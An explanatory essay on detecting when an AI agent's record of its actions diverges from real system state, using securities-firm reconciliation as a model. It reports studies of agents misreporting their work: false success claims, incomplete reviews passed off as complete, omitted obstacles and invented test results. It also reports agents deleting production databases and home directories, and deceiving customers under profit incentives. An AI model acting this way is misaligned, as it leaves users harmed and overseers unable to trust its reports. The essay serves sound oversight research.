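# Detecting when an AI agent's record of its actions no longer matches the world

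## Two records of the same actions, in an AI agent and in a securities firm

An AI agent on an airline's help desk tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and sent a $686 refund to the customer's card, but the airline's database has no record of the refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses this example to introduce what it calls false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows that it did not.

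The agent's record of its own work and the airline's record should match on that refund, and anyone who relies on the agent needs to know when they don't. Securities firms have long had the same problem with their books. They deal with it through reconciliation, which means comparing two separately kept records item by item and explaining every difference. Whether reconciliation can work for AI agents depends a good deal on what kind of record an agent keeps.

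### How an agent acts and where it keeps its record

An agent here is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can act on other systems as well as write text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then either writes a message to the user or requests a tool call, which is a structured instruction such as "run this command" or "refund this order". The software executes the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message instead of requesting another tool call.

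The harness is the software around the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes it as processing inputs, orchestrating tool calls and returning the results. The model therefore never operates the payment system directly. It requests an action and receives text in return. The loop also ends with a message. In Bolin's example, the agent announces that it has added a file the user asked for, and the stopping condition doesn't check whether the file exists.

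A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) it can handle in a single query, counting input and output together. Anthropic's writing on context engineering says that system instructions, tools, external data and message history all take up space in the window. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and fill it. When the token count passes a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, a process called compaction. From then on, the agent works from a condensed version of what it did.

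An agent's record of its actions can be in four places. The first is the context, which holds the message history, including each tool call and its output, until compaction shortens it. The second is notes on disk, which remain after the session ends. In one coding experiment at Anthropic, an agent broke a product specification into a task list, and a second agent built the features one at a time and left files for later sessions to use. The third is a structured ledger with an entry for every action, such as the session log in Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, an append-only list of every model call, tool call and result. The fourth is the final report, the message that a customer or manager reads.

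These four can contradict each other. A log may show that the refund call returned an error while the agent announces the refund in its closing message. They also differ in how closely they are tied to anything outside the agent. In the refund simulation of *trajectory-judge* (2026), the agent has seven tools, and the one for replying to the customer never fails. The simulated environment ignores the text of the reply, so the agent can write anything there without changing any order.

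### Believed state, world state and divergence

The believed state is the state of affairs recorded in the agent's context, notes, ledger and reports. The world state is the actual state of the systems the agent acts on, such as the rows in the payment database and the orders at the supplier. Anthropic makes the same distinction for people who test agents. The agent may end the transcript by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

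A divergence is a difference between believed state and world state that an expected delay does not explain. Suppose card refunds normally take three days to post, and an agent records a refund as sent on Monday. It is not a divergence if the card account shows no refund on Tuesday, but it is if the account still shows none the following Monday.

Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, give a formal version. They model the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of acting under incomplete information. The environment has a true state $s_t$, which the agent cannot observe directly, so the agent maintains a belief state $b_t$. After an action $a_t$ the environment moves to a new state, the agent receives an observation $o_{t+1}$ that shows part of it, and the belief updates:

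$$b_{t+1} = f(o_{t+1}, r_t, a_t, b_t, m_{t+1})$$

Here $f$ is the update rule, $m_{t+1}$ is the agent's memory and $r_t$ is feedback from the environment. The true state is not in the formula, so it can affect the belief only through the observation and the feedback. If those are missing or misleading, nothing else in the update will correct the belief. In one of their examples, a command to turn off the lights works 90% of the time, and network latency or a system error leaves the lights on the other 10%. An agent that records "lights off" because it sent the command will be wrong one time in ten. Checking the lights first will make the record more accurate, as long as the check is reliable.

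Lin and colleagues treat $b_t$ as the agent's internal understanding of its environment. "Believed state" is a narrower term that implies nothing about a model's inner life and covers only what an overseer can read. When Codex compacts a conversation, for example, the new list includes an encrypted item that, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". The person running Codex cannot read that item, so although it may well affect what the agent does next, it enters the believed state only when its effects appear in a note, a tool call or a message.

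### Faults that are not divergence

An agent can do harm while its records are accurate. For example, an agent whose operator has told it to keep money in the company might give store credit to a customer who is owed cash, and log it as store credit. The goal is wrong and the customer has good reason to complain, but the log matches the company's system.

Reconciliation also misses bad decisions based on true facts. The refund tool in *trajectory-judge* checks that the order exists, that nobody has refunded it already, and that the amount is positive and within the order total, but it does not check eligibility. An agent can read the purchase date correctly, refund an order that is past the refund window, and record the refund accurately. Such cases are probably common. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations, such as a skipped policy check, in 27% to 78%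 of the runs that a customer-service benchmark had graded as successes. The final database state was correct in all of these runs, so comparing final states would not have revealed the violations.

Lying is harder to identify, because a lie and an honest mistake can leave the same trace. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a benchmark for telling them apart, which puts customer-service agents in 112 cases where the company may profit by denying a customer something. Before each conversation, the same model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, with no customer present and no business incentive. A later false claim counts towards the deception score only if the customer is owed the remedy and the model answered correctly. This establishes only that the model knew about the entitlement, so the researchers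 have to assess other false claims, such as an invented fee or deadline, separately.

A company whose agent handles live payments can rarely stage a test like that before every transaction. But it can check outcomes as the benchmark does, by reading them from the state of the environment and ignoring the agent's claims about them. This reveals a missing refund whether the agent lied, misread an error message or lost a line when its context was compacted. Checks that compare records therefore don't need to establish the motive, although someone will have to consider it when deciding whether to keep using the agent. These checks will miss a lie about something no outside system records.

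### How a securities firm keeps track of what it owns

A trade is an agreement to buy or sell a security, say 100 shares, at a given price. Settlement comes later, when the seller delivers the shares and the buyer pays. US share trades now settle one business day after the trade, but in the 1960s the convention was five. Until settlement, the firm's books normally show shares that are due but have not arrived. If the settlement date passes without delivery, the trade becomes a "fail".

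Other institutions hold most of the firm's securities. A custodian, usually a bank, holds securities on the owner's behalf. A depository holds them for many banks and brokers at once and transfers ownership by changing entries in its own accounts, so no paper has to move. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) started a service of this kind in 1968. Time's *Wall Street* reported that the service would end the physical transfer of stock certificates in brokers' names, which accounted for 75% of the exchange's trading.

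A firm's position is the quantity of a security that it holds or owes according to its books. Matching pairs the corresponding entries in two records, and a break is an item on which the records still differ afterward.

*Management and Operational Deficiencies*, a chapter of a 1971 report to Congress by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokers, explains that a broker needs two sets of books. One is in money, and the other, the stock record, is in units of each security because market prices keep changing after the trade. Every holding appears in the stock record twice. A "long" entry shows whose certificates they are, and a "short" entry shows where they are. (Traders use these words differently, and by "short" they mean having sold something one does not own.) If a broker has pledged a customer's 100 shares at a bank, the stock record has 100 long under the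 customer and 100 short under the bank, and the two sides must be equal.

Stock record differences, as the SEC called them, are now known as breaks. In a short difference, the firm's books show that it owes someone securities that it does not have and cannot locate. In a long difference, the firm has securities but does not know whose they are. Some differences are clerical errors, such as entering 100 common shares on one side and 100 preferred shares on the other. Others mean that certificates are missing. Until someone finds the cause, the firm cannot tell which kind it has. The SEC pointed out that even a clerical error may force a firm to buy replacement shares, because it cannot prove that the error was only clerical.

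### The crisis of 1967 to 1970

In 1965 the NYSE projected that it would trade 9 to 11 million shares a day by 1975. By 1967, days of 15 million were not uncommon, and that year's total was a third higher than the year before. The SEC's *Study of Unsafe and Unsound Practices of Brokers and Dealers* (1971) describes how records then fell behind in the back offices, the departments that processed the trades. By the time clerks had looked into one day's errors, a larger number had accumulated. Some firms moved their records onto computers without also keeping manual ones, so when the machines malfunctioned there was no second record to check against. Fails to deliver at NYSE firms rose from about $850 million at the end of 1966 to $4.1 billion two years later. The exchange began closing one day a week, which Financial History (2025) attributes to the need to work through the backlog.

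Then firms lost track of the securities themselves. According to the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025), many firms could not locate securities belonging to their customers, and others had large quantities on hand without knowing who owned them. Back-office staff found that they could steal. The SEC Historical Society cites an estimate that $100 million to $400 million was stolen from investors between 1964 and 1969. It also reports that 160 NYSE member organizations disappeared after the market began to fall in May 1969, about half of them through mergers.

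Bad records were one of several causes. Share prices fell by 35% in a year, and the SEC listed inadequate and impermanent capital first among the industry's defects. But the record-keeping failures were expensive. NYSE members' losses from errors and bad debts grew from $7.8 million in 1961 to $107.7 million in 1969. At two firms, Blair & Co. and Dempsey-Tegeler, unresolved short differences in 1969 were twice each firm's net worth. The exchange's president wrote in 1970 that over 90% of the estimated cost of liquidating ten failed members came from paperwork and record-keeping problems at five of them.

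Until then, firms had found short differences only at the annual audit, when the auditors counted every certificate in the broker's possession. An error could be many months old by that point, and the SEC observed that the delay made some virtually impossible to resolve. In November 1971 the SEC adopted Rule 17a-13, which requires brokers to count their securities at least once a quarter and compare the count with their records.

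An agent with a payment tool is in much the same position as those brokers. The broker acts through a custodian or depository and the agent through a payment processor or booking site, all run by other parties, and both choose their next action from their own records. O'Reilly's *Reconciliation*, a chapter from a textbook on financial operations, gives an example in which a firm's records and its latest bank statement both show $1,000. The firm pays out $900 and then learns from the next statement that it is several hundred dollars overdrawn. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an agent made a similar mistake with a flight booking. The agent clicked through the booking pages without taking the snapshots that would have shown whether the clicks had worked, and treated the reservation as confirmed. It then created two real Google Calendar events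 with flight numbers and a reservation number, and told the user that the booking was complete.

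## How an agent's record goes wrong

The agent that booked the flight never looked at the result of its clicks. An agent that reads every reply can still have a false record, because a reply may be wrong, missing, incomplete or out of date, or the agent may lose it later. The table illustrates these causes with an invented task, refunding an order.

| Cause | What the agent saw | What it recorded | What was true |
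|---|---|---|---|
| A tool reports success without acting | "Success" | Refund sent | No refund |
| A lost reply | A timeout | First attempt failed, second one sent | Two refunds |
| A side effect nobody requested | "Success" | One refund sent | One refund, and a cancelled subscription |
| A change made by someone else | No refund on the order an hour ago | Refund still due | A colleague has refunded it since |
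| Lost memory | A summary that omits the refund | Refund still due | The agent has already sent it |

### A tool that reports success without acting

Many command-line programs ask for confirmation before they do anything, on the assumption that a person is at the keyboard. When an agent runs such a program, the harness controls the program's input. If the harness closes that input, the program reads an end-of-file marker instead of an answer and uses a default, which is often to do nothing. If it then exits with status 0, the code for finishing without error, the agent records the job as done.

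In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. These failures violate what they call the return assumption, that each tool call returns within a bounded time with the requested action finished. They collected 158 invocations of 77 programs that wait for user input, such as a confirmation, a password or a menu choice. They ran each invocation three times with closed input, three times with an open pipe to which nobody wrote and, except on Windows, three times with a terminal at which nobody typed. They then checked separately whether the requested action had happened.

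| Outcome when nobody answers | Closed input (156) | Open pipe (157) | Terminal (125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits until something stops it | 14 | 101 | 123 |
| Fails with an error status | 81 | 35 | 0 |
| Returns status 0 without the requested action | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Acts without the confirmation | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Completes normally | 31 | 13 | 2 |

The 18 included `docker system prune`, which removed nothing, and `rm -i`, which left the files in place. The 12 programs that went ahead without confirmation can do more damage. One of them, `ssh-keygen`, wrote a login key with an empty passphrase. In one of the study's test tasks, a migration script dropped a database and returned 0, but the agent reported that the rows "are still present".

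The 18 commands are 11.5% of a set that the researchers chose because they prompt for input, so the rate over everything an agent runs must be much lower. But agents normally run commands with the input closed. The researchers tested eight widely used harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and seven close the input when no terminal is attached. Prompts also occur in ordinary work. In 89,047 public trajectories (step-by-step records of agent runs), the researchers found 1,345 calls that waited for input. They replayed 123 such calls from one benchmark, and 70 waited again. Closing the input ended all 70 waits. 41 of those commands returned status 0, but 12 of the 41 had not done their work.

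Keeping the input open doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the agent then cannot tell a program that is waiting from one that is busy. The researchers' repair, also called RECEIPT, keeps the input open and returns the true state of the process to the agent:

1. RECEIPT starts the command with its input open and supplies no answer, so the program waits instead of taking a default.
2. Every 0.1 seconds it reads three facts from the operating system about each thread $t$ of the command: the system call $s_t$ that the thread is in, the set $D_t$ of inputs that the call is waiting on, and the processor time used.
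3. It marks the thread as a candidate if

$$s_t \in S_{\text{in}} \;\wedge\; D_t \cap C \neq \emptyset \;\wedge\; D_t \cap F = \emptyset$$

Here $S_{\text{in}}$ is the set of calls that wait for input, $C$ is the set of inputs that RECEIPT controls, and $F$ is the set of inputs that another party could still fill, such as a network connection. The last condition prevents RECEIPT from mistaking a slow download for a question.

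4. If this lasts a full second, with no output and almost no processor time, RECEIPT treats the command as waiting for an answer.
5. It normally stops the command and gives the agent a short report. The report names the program, quotes its last line of output as the likely question, states whether RECEIPT ended the process, and marks any earlier effects of the command as unverified.
6. The agent decides what to do, for example running the command again with an option that supplies the answer.

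Some harnesses need one more rule because they type the agent's keystrokes into a terminal that stays open between commands, and the agent may have queued its next command before a question appears. In the migration task, a harness called Terminus 2 delivered a queued `cd` command to the script as its answer, and the script rebuilt the database. RECEIPT holds back each keystroke until the agent has read all earlier reports, including the pending question. With this rule, the agent saw the question and answered "n".

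The researchers tested how this affects an agent's claims with pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the program asks a question before performing the requested action. A hidden check of the final state identified the false successes. On the tasks with a question, five models made 225 runs in each condition. There were 34 false successes with closed input, 28 with a plain terminal and 9 with RECEIPT. The number of completed tasks rose from 153 with closed input to 176 with RECEIPT. A cut-down version that stopped commands waiting for input but gave the agent only a one-line notice still had 20 false successes, so much of the gain seems to come from telling the agent what the program was waiting for.

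Telling the agent to verify the goal state before finishing helped much less. With one of the five models, closed input produced 6 false successes in 45 runs without that instruction and 5 with it.

The five models come from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which are well behind today's best. A stronger model might list the files after a clean-up command without being told to, so the drop from 34 to 9 is probably a poor guide to how much current agents would benefit. The skipped actions don't depend on the model, though. RECEIPT also used 7.9 million tokens, compared with 4.4 million for closed input. In a separate test, it reported only 85% of the waits but raised no false alarms.

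A command can also change on its way to the program. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, replayed 47,828 shell calls from developers' sessions on Windows, using stand-in programs that reported what each layer of software received without executing anything. An agent may write `console.log("test")` while the program receives `console.log(test)`, because a layer in between stripped the quotation marks. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. Where it altered backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases. The agent's log then contains the command the agent wrote, with no sign that a different one ran.

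### A lost reply

An agent asks a payment service to charge a customer, and the call times out. The request may have disappeared on the way. The charge may have gone through and only the reply disappeared, or the request may still be in a queue. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, calls two outcomes $s$ and $s'$ observation-equivalent when the agent has no way to tell them apart. The response $o$ that the agent receives must be equally likely under both:

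$$P(o \mid s) = P(o \mid s')$$

Anything the agent looks up before the action's effect is visible must also return the same result whichever outcome occurred. For a timeout, all three outcomes are observation-equivalent. The outcome of the charge can be called indeterminate, meaning that the agent cannot tell from the available evidence whether, or how fully, the action took effect. If the agent records anything more definite, it is guessing.

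Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, consider an agent that doesn't know whether its payment of an invoice went through. If the agent assumes the payment failed, it will retry and may pay twice. If it assumes the payment succeeded, it may close the order without the supplier ever receiving the money. If it reverses the payment to be safe, it may issue a refund for money that never moved. Classical transaction systems resolve this uncertainty through a recovery procedure that all the participants run. An outside tool runs no such procedure, so the outcome stays unknown until the tool offers a way to resolve it.

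Li measured how agents handle injected faults, using six simulated services and a hidden ledger of every effect that took place. The experiments covered nine models and 25,930 runs. When a write had gone through but the reply was missing, the six frontier models almost always checked whether it had gone through before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs.

Agents duplicated the charge in 56% of runs where the first request was still on its way when the call timed out. In these cases, the agent reads the list of charges, finds nothing, and sends the charge again. The first request then arrives, 90 seconds after the agent sent it. The agent's record that the first charge failed was a reasonable reading of what it saw. The way agents waited before retrying did not help, and all 123 that waited at least a minute still produced a duplicate. Nearly all of these were using services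 whose listings lag behind events. They waited out the lag from the moment of the error, but the request had not yet taken effect.

In another of Li's faults, the network delivers a single request twice and the agent receives an ordinary success message. The same frontier models ended up with duplicates in 74% of these runs. Retry rules can't prevent these duplicates, because the success message gives the agent no reason to retry.

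Across the whole experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. This rate comes from runs with a fault, so it doesn't measure how often a payment agent in normal use charges someone twice.

A harness can also stop a process without notifying the agent. In the *RECEIPT* tests, Codex CLI on Windows killed a 100-second process after 10 to 14 seconds, and the agent described it as "still running".

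### A side effect nobody requested

An agent's record can be right about everything the agent meant to do but still leave something out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but did not escape the character, which is also shorthand for the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead. In another, the agent said "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Where a report gave the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong and 21% recognised the harm and apologised. The researchers classed the remaining 11% as lying, for example by inventing test results.

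An agent often has no way to notice that its record is wrong, because the text of a command does not list the command's effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs `cargo build` to compile a project with a malicious dependency. The dependency's build script reads the user's SSH key, a login credential, and edits the configuration of the user's shell. The agent sees ordinary build output and records a successful build, which is true but omits what the script did to the key and the shell configuration.

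To test whether agents would act on the missing information, the researchers built a filesystem that shows the agent what each command changed and lets it undo those changes. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task.

People post such reports because something went wrong, so the collection can't show how common side effects are. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) gives a rate for business software, based on an audit of tasks in which the agent only had to look something up, so any write was unrequested. An agent working through a command line wrote something in 9 of 465 such tasks, and an agent with a fixed set of tools did so in 2 of 466. Those rates are low, though they could add up over thousands of tasks. The benchmark's normal checks could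 not have caught these writes, because they only test whether the requested state exists at the end. The audit covered the requests that agents sent and the replies they got, but it didn't compare the systems before and after, so it could have missed an effect that, like the stolen key, was hidden inside a legitimate request.

### A change made after the agent last looked

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) describes an agent that reads a shop's free-shipping threshold from a configuration file and keeps it in its context. Someone then edits the file. When the agent next answers a question about shipping, it gives the old figure. The record was correct when the agent made it, and no tool call failed.

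*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents deal with changes of this kind. In its clinic task, the agent uses a user's mail, calendar and a booking portal to choose a compatible appointment. After the agent sees a session's location on the portal, the test software moves the session without announcing the change. The agent can reopen the original page at any time and see the new location.

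Claude Opus 5 made a correct booking in 0 of 16 such tasks. It booked correctly in 2 of 16 when the confirmation step included a reminder to verify the session and a link to the page, and in 15 of 16 when that step also displayed the new location. So the model could use the current location when it was shown, but rarely looked it up, even when given a link.

A second task involved insurance claims, where the correct payment was

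$$\text{approved} = \min(\text{claimed} - \text{deductible},\ \text{current limit})$$

and the limit changed after the agent had read the policy. Suppose a customer claims $1,000 with a $100 deductible, and the limit has dropped from $1,200 to $700. An agent relying on its earlier reading would approve $900, which is $200 too much.

Opus 5 reopened the policy without prompting and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got 1 of 10 right unaided and 9 of 10 when the approval page displayed the current policy again, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 0 to 5. The instructions may explain why Opus 5 rechecked the policy but not the clinic, since the insurance task referred explicitly to the policy in force at approval and the clinic task had no equivalent. The samples are small, and after a correction for all the tests in the study, the Sonnet result is no longer statistically significant,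 though the jump from 2 to 15 in the clinic task still is.

### Memory lost in a crash or a summary

In February 2026 an agent named Lobstar Wilde sent about $450,000 worth of cryptocurrency to a stranger who had asked for roughly $320. Its developer, who writes as pashpashpash, explained the loss in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent ran on the OpenClaw agent software and had a Twitter account and a wallet with $50,000 in it. Strangers had created a token in its name and given it 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent had developed a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money in its replies.

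OpenClaw compacts long conversations, as Codex does, but first it prompts the agent to write anything important to files on disk. In one case that step never ran because a tool call with a name of more than 200 characters had entered the conversation, and the model provider rejected every request that included it. Compaction failed too, because writing a summary also requires a request to the model. The developer had to start a new session, which discarded the conversation.

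The files that survived held the agent's description of its own personality, its long-term memory, its notes on tools, its daily notes and its library. The agent lost whatever existed only in the conversation, including every balance it had checked and the fact that it already owned 52 million tokens. The developer told it to catch up by reading the old conversations. Reading them restored its habit of buying tokens and giving them away, but not its knowledge of what its wallet held.

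A stranger then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus infection. The agent bought around $300 worth of the token. It checked its balance, saw 52 million tokens, assumed these were the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

The agent did check, then, and the balance it read was accurate. It checked only after buying, so it had no opening balance for the comparison it needed:

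$$\text{amount bought} = \text{closing balance} - \text{opening balance}$$

The agent treated its closing balance as the amount it had just bought, which in effect set its opening balance to zero. At the developer's valuation, $300 would have bought about 35,000 tokens, so the agent overestimated the purchase by a factor of about 1,500. Checking the balance before the purchase would have exposed the error, and checking the quantity on the trade confirmation probably would have too. This diagnosis explains why the agent sent its whole balance, but it should be treated with some caution because it comes from the developer, and publicity about the loss brought trading fees into the agent's wallet.

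Compaction can introduce errors even when it works as intended. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examined 667 summaries written with OpenClaw's compaction prompt during tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. Because the prompt asks for decisions and open to-dos as well as facts, the summarizing model mixes the results of tool calls with its own inferences, and the agent cannot later tell them apart. Of the entries listed as open to-dos, 67.7% had no source in the tool results or the previous summary, compared with 3.4% of those listed as exact identifiers.

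Min and Chen then traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was acting on a specific entry in its summary. Of those entries, 22 had no source, 3 contradicted what the tools had returned and 4 were properly supported. One user had asked the agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became a to-do to text the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. The user's original wording was still in the agent's context when it sent them.

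The 67.7% is not an error rate, because a to-do is a plan and can be good without a source. A model also did the labelling, and Min and Chen treat the resulting shares as upper bounds. The three contradicted entries are the clearest divergences, but the unsupported ones are also difficult for someone overseeing an agent, because they look exactly like facts.

Agents also lose track of their progress. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) restored the same saved state at 590 compaction points and let an agent continue from each with either its raw recent history or the summary. Agents with the summary immediately ran into more blocked actions, and then repeated more calls that they had already made. Such repetition does more harm when a call sends a payment than when it only reads data. In a separate test with finished tasks and very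 little context, the agent stopped in 45% of samples when it had a summary, 67% when it had the full history, and 77% when it had only the latest turns and no summary.

The user's instructions can disappear in the same way. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports of file misuse in which instructions had dropped out of the agent's context, which can happen when the harness compacts a long session.

### A record file left on another computer

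Terraform builds cloud infrastructure from configuration files. It lists the resources it manages in a state file and compares this list with the configuration to determine what to create or delete. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata) describes how he and a coding agent worked from the wrong state file.

On February 26, 2026, Grigorev had a Claude Code agent deploy a small website through the Terraform setup that already ran a course platform for DataTalks.Club. The agent had advised keeping the two separate, but sharing the setup would save $5 to $10 a month. The state file, Terraform's record of the existing infrastructure, was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform began creating everything from scratch. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the operation, but Terraform had already created some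 duplicates.

Grigorev told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates, and it started doing so through Amazon's command-line tool. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev did not notice. It then proposed running `terraform destroy`, a command that deletes everything listed in the state file. It reasoned that Terraform had created the duplicates, so removing them through Terraform would be cleaner. Grigorev found this logical and let it continue. The command deleted the platform's network, load balancers, automated backups and database, which held two and a half years of coursework. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored the database 24 hours later.

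In the first divergence, the record was empty but the infrastructure existed. The second was harder to catch because the old state file listed resources that existed, so checking it against Amazon's records might well have turned up few differences on the production side. The agent was wrong about which resources the file listed. It had already identified the duplicates, and comparing that list with the state file before running the command would probably have shown that the file listed different resources. Grigorev calls the incident his own fault. He now keeps the state file in shared storage and runs every destructive command himself.

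## What an agent's reports and logs can and cannot show

Most people hand work to an agent so they don't have to follow every step. Afterwards they can read the agent's final report, read the transcript of its tool calls and their results, or check the systems it worked on. The table shows which of these would reveal each of five possible faults in the refund task.

| Fault | Final report | Transcript | World state |
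|---|---|---|---|
| The refund call returned an error, but the agent announced a refund | No | Yes | Yes |
| The refund tool returned "success" without acting | No | No | Yes |
| The network delivered one refund request twice | No | No | Yes |
| The refund also cancelled a subscription | No | Only if the tool's reply mentions it | Yes, if someone checks subscriptions |
| The agent claimed to have read the refund policy but never opened it | No | Yes | No |

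The world state shows the most, but it also has gaps. Someone with only the payment records couldn't tell that the agent skipped reading the policy, because reading a document usually doesn't change a database.

### The final report

On its own, a final report can reveal a failure only if the agent admits it or contradicts itself. Advani measured how often agents admit failure, using published runs from two benchmarks. The larger set has 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Software compares each run's final state with the correct result, and 1,730 runs failed. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the closing message. Phrases like "all set" counted as a claim of success, and phrases like "I cannot" as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, went into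 a third group. A human reader checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them.

The second set comes from AppWorld. Its agents write "success" or "fail" into a status field when they finish, so the label doesn't depend on wording. Advani used 1,879 failed runs that had a status.

| Setting | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
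| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% | 24.2% | none |

These are shares of failed runs. Across all the tau2-bench runs, including the successful ones, about 6% were false successes.

The AppWorld figure is probably a poor guide to current agents. The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are several generations old. Advani also left out two agent designs that wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome. The tau2-bench models are newer, though still behind today's best, and their results differed widely. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview's. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in these runs its reasoning tended to conclude that the action should have worked, and the model did not check whether it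 had.

The low telecom rate may be partly due to the simulated customer, who can check the state independently and could presumably object if a phone still had no signal after the agent had declared it fixed. Advani suggests that such checks may suppress false success. But telecom is the only setting in the data where the customer can check, and it produced just 15 false successes. Its tasks also differ from those in the other settings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the customer's checks.

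A report can also mislead by leaving things out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured omissions in SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions recorded from real developers. They matched the claims in each report to the tool calls in the log, and defined omission as the share of calls that no claim matched:

$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{m}{n}$$

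Here $n$ is the number of tool calls in the log, and $m$ is the number that at least one claim refers to. If an agent makes 50 tool calls and its report refers to 5 of them, omission is 0.9. Over 5,115 sessions, reports referred to about one action in eleven. A model given only the report recovered roughly a fifth of the types of action in the log.

Much of this omission is harmless. Few developers want a list of every file the agent opened, and the measure gives reading a file the same weight as deleting one. It also matches each claim to at most one action, so "I ran the tests" covers a single call even if the agent ran them ten times. Two other results are more concerning. Reports covered no more of the log in sessions where the developer later had to correct the agent than in other sessions. And the further an agent's actions departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to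 resemble the plan. A developer who has read the plan may therefore find a less accurate report more familiar.

Newer models' reports don't necessarily leave out less. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two of OpenAI's tests, these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex made such omissions much rarer.

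### The transcript

The harness normally writes the transcript as the calls happen, so a reader can check the agent's claims against it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, using a set of tests called OverclaimBench. They gave twelve models five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. The files for each job fitted within every model's context window, and some contained planted defects.

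Software then searched each transcript for lines that occur in only one file. If at least one such line had reached the agent, the file counted as read. A model judge used the agent's report and the list of unread files to classify what the agent had claimed about its coverage.

Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. This rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

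| What the agent did | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read at least part of every file. Unread text accounts for much of this difference. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most defects, but their readers knew there was more to review.

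In a further experiment, Smyth and colleagues required some agents to pass parts of the review to subagents, separate agents that report back to the first. Coverage improved, but between 83% and 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

The researchers wanted demanding reviews and developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. Simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behavior, so the 67.9% rate applies to long, tedious reviews. Easier work would probably give a lower rate.

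*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines 435 reports on ordinary work, sampled from SWE-chat. It compares the claims in each report with the conversation and tool results that came before it, and counts a claim as unfaithful if those records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established. Of the reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The developers had all agreed to publish their sessions, so company code is missing from the sample.

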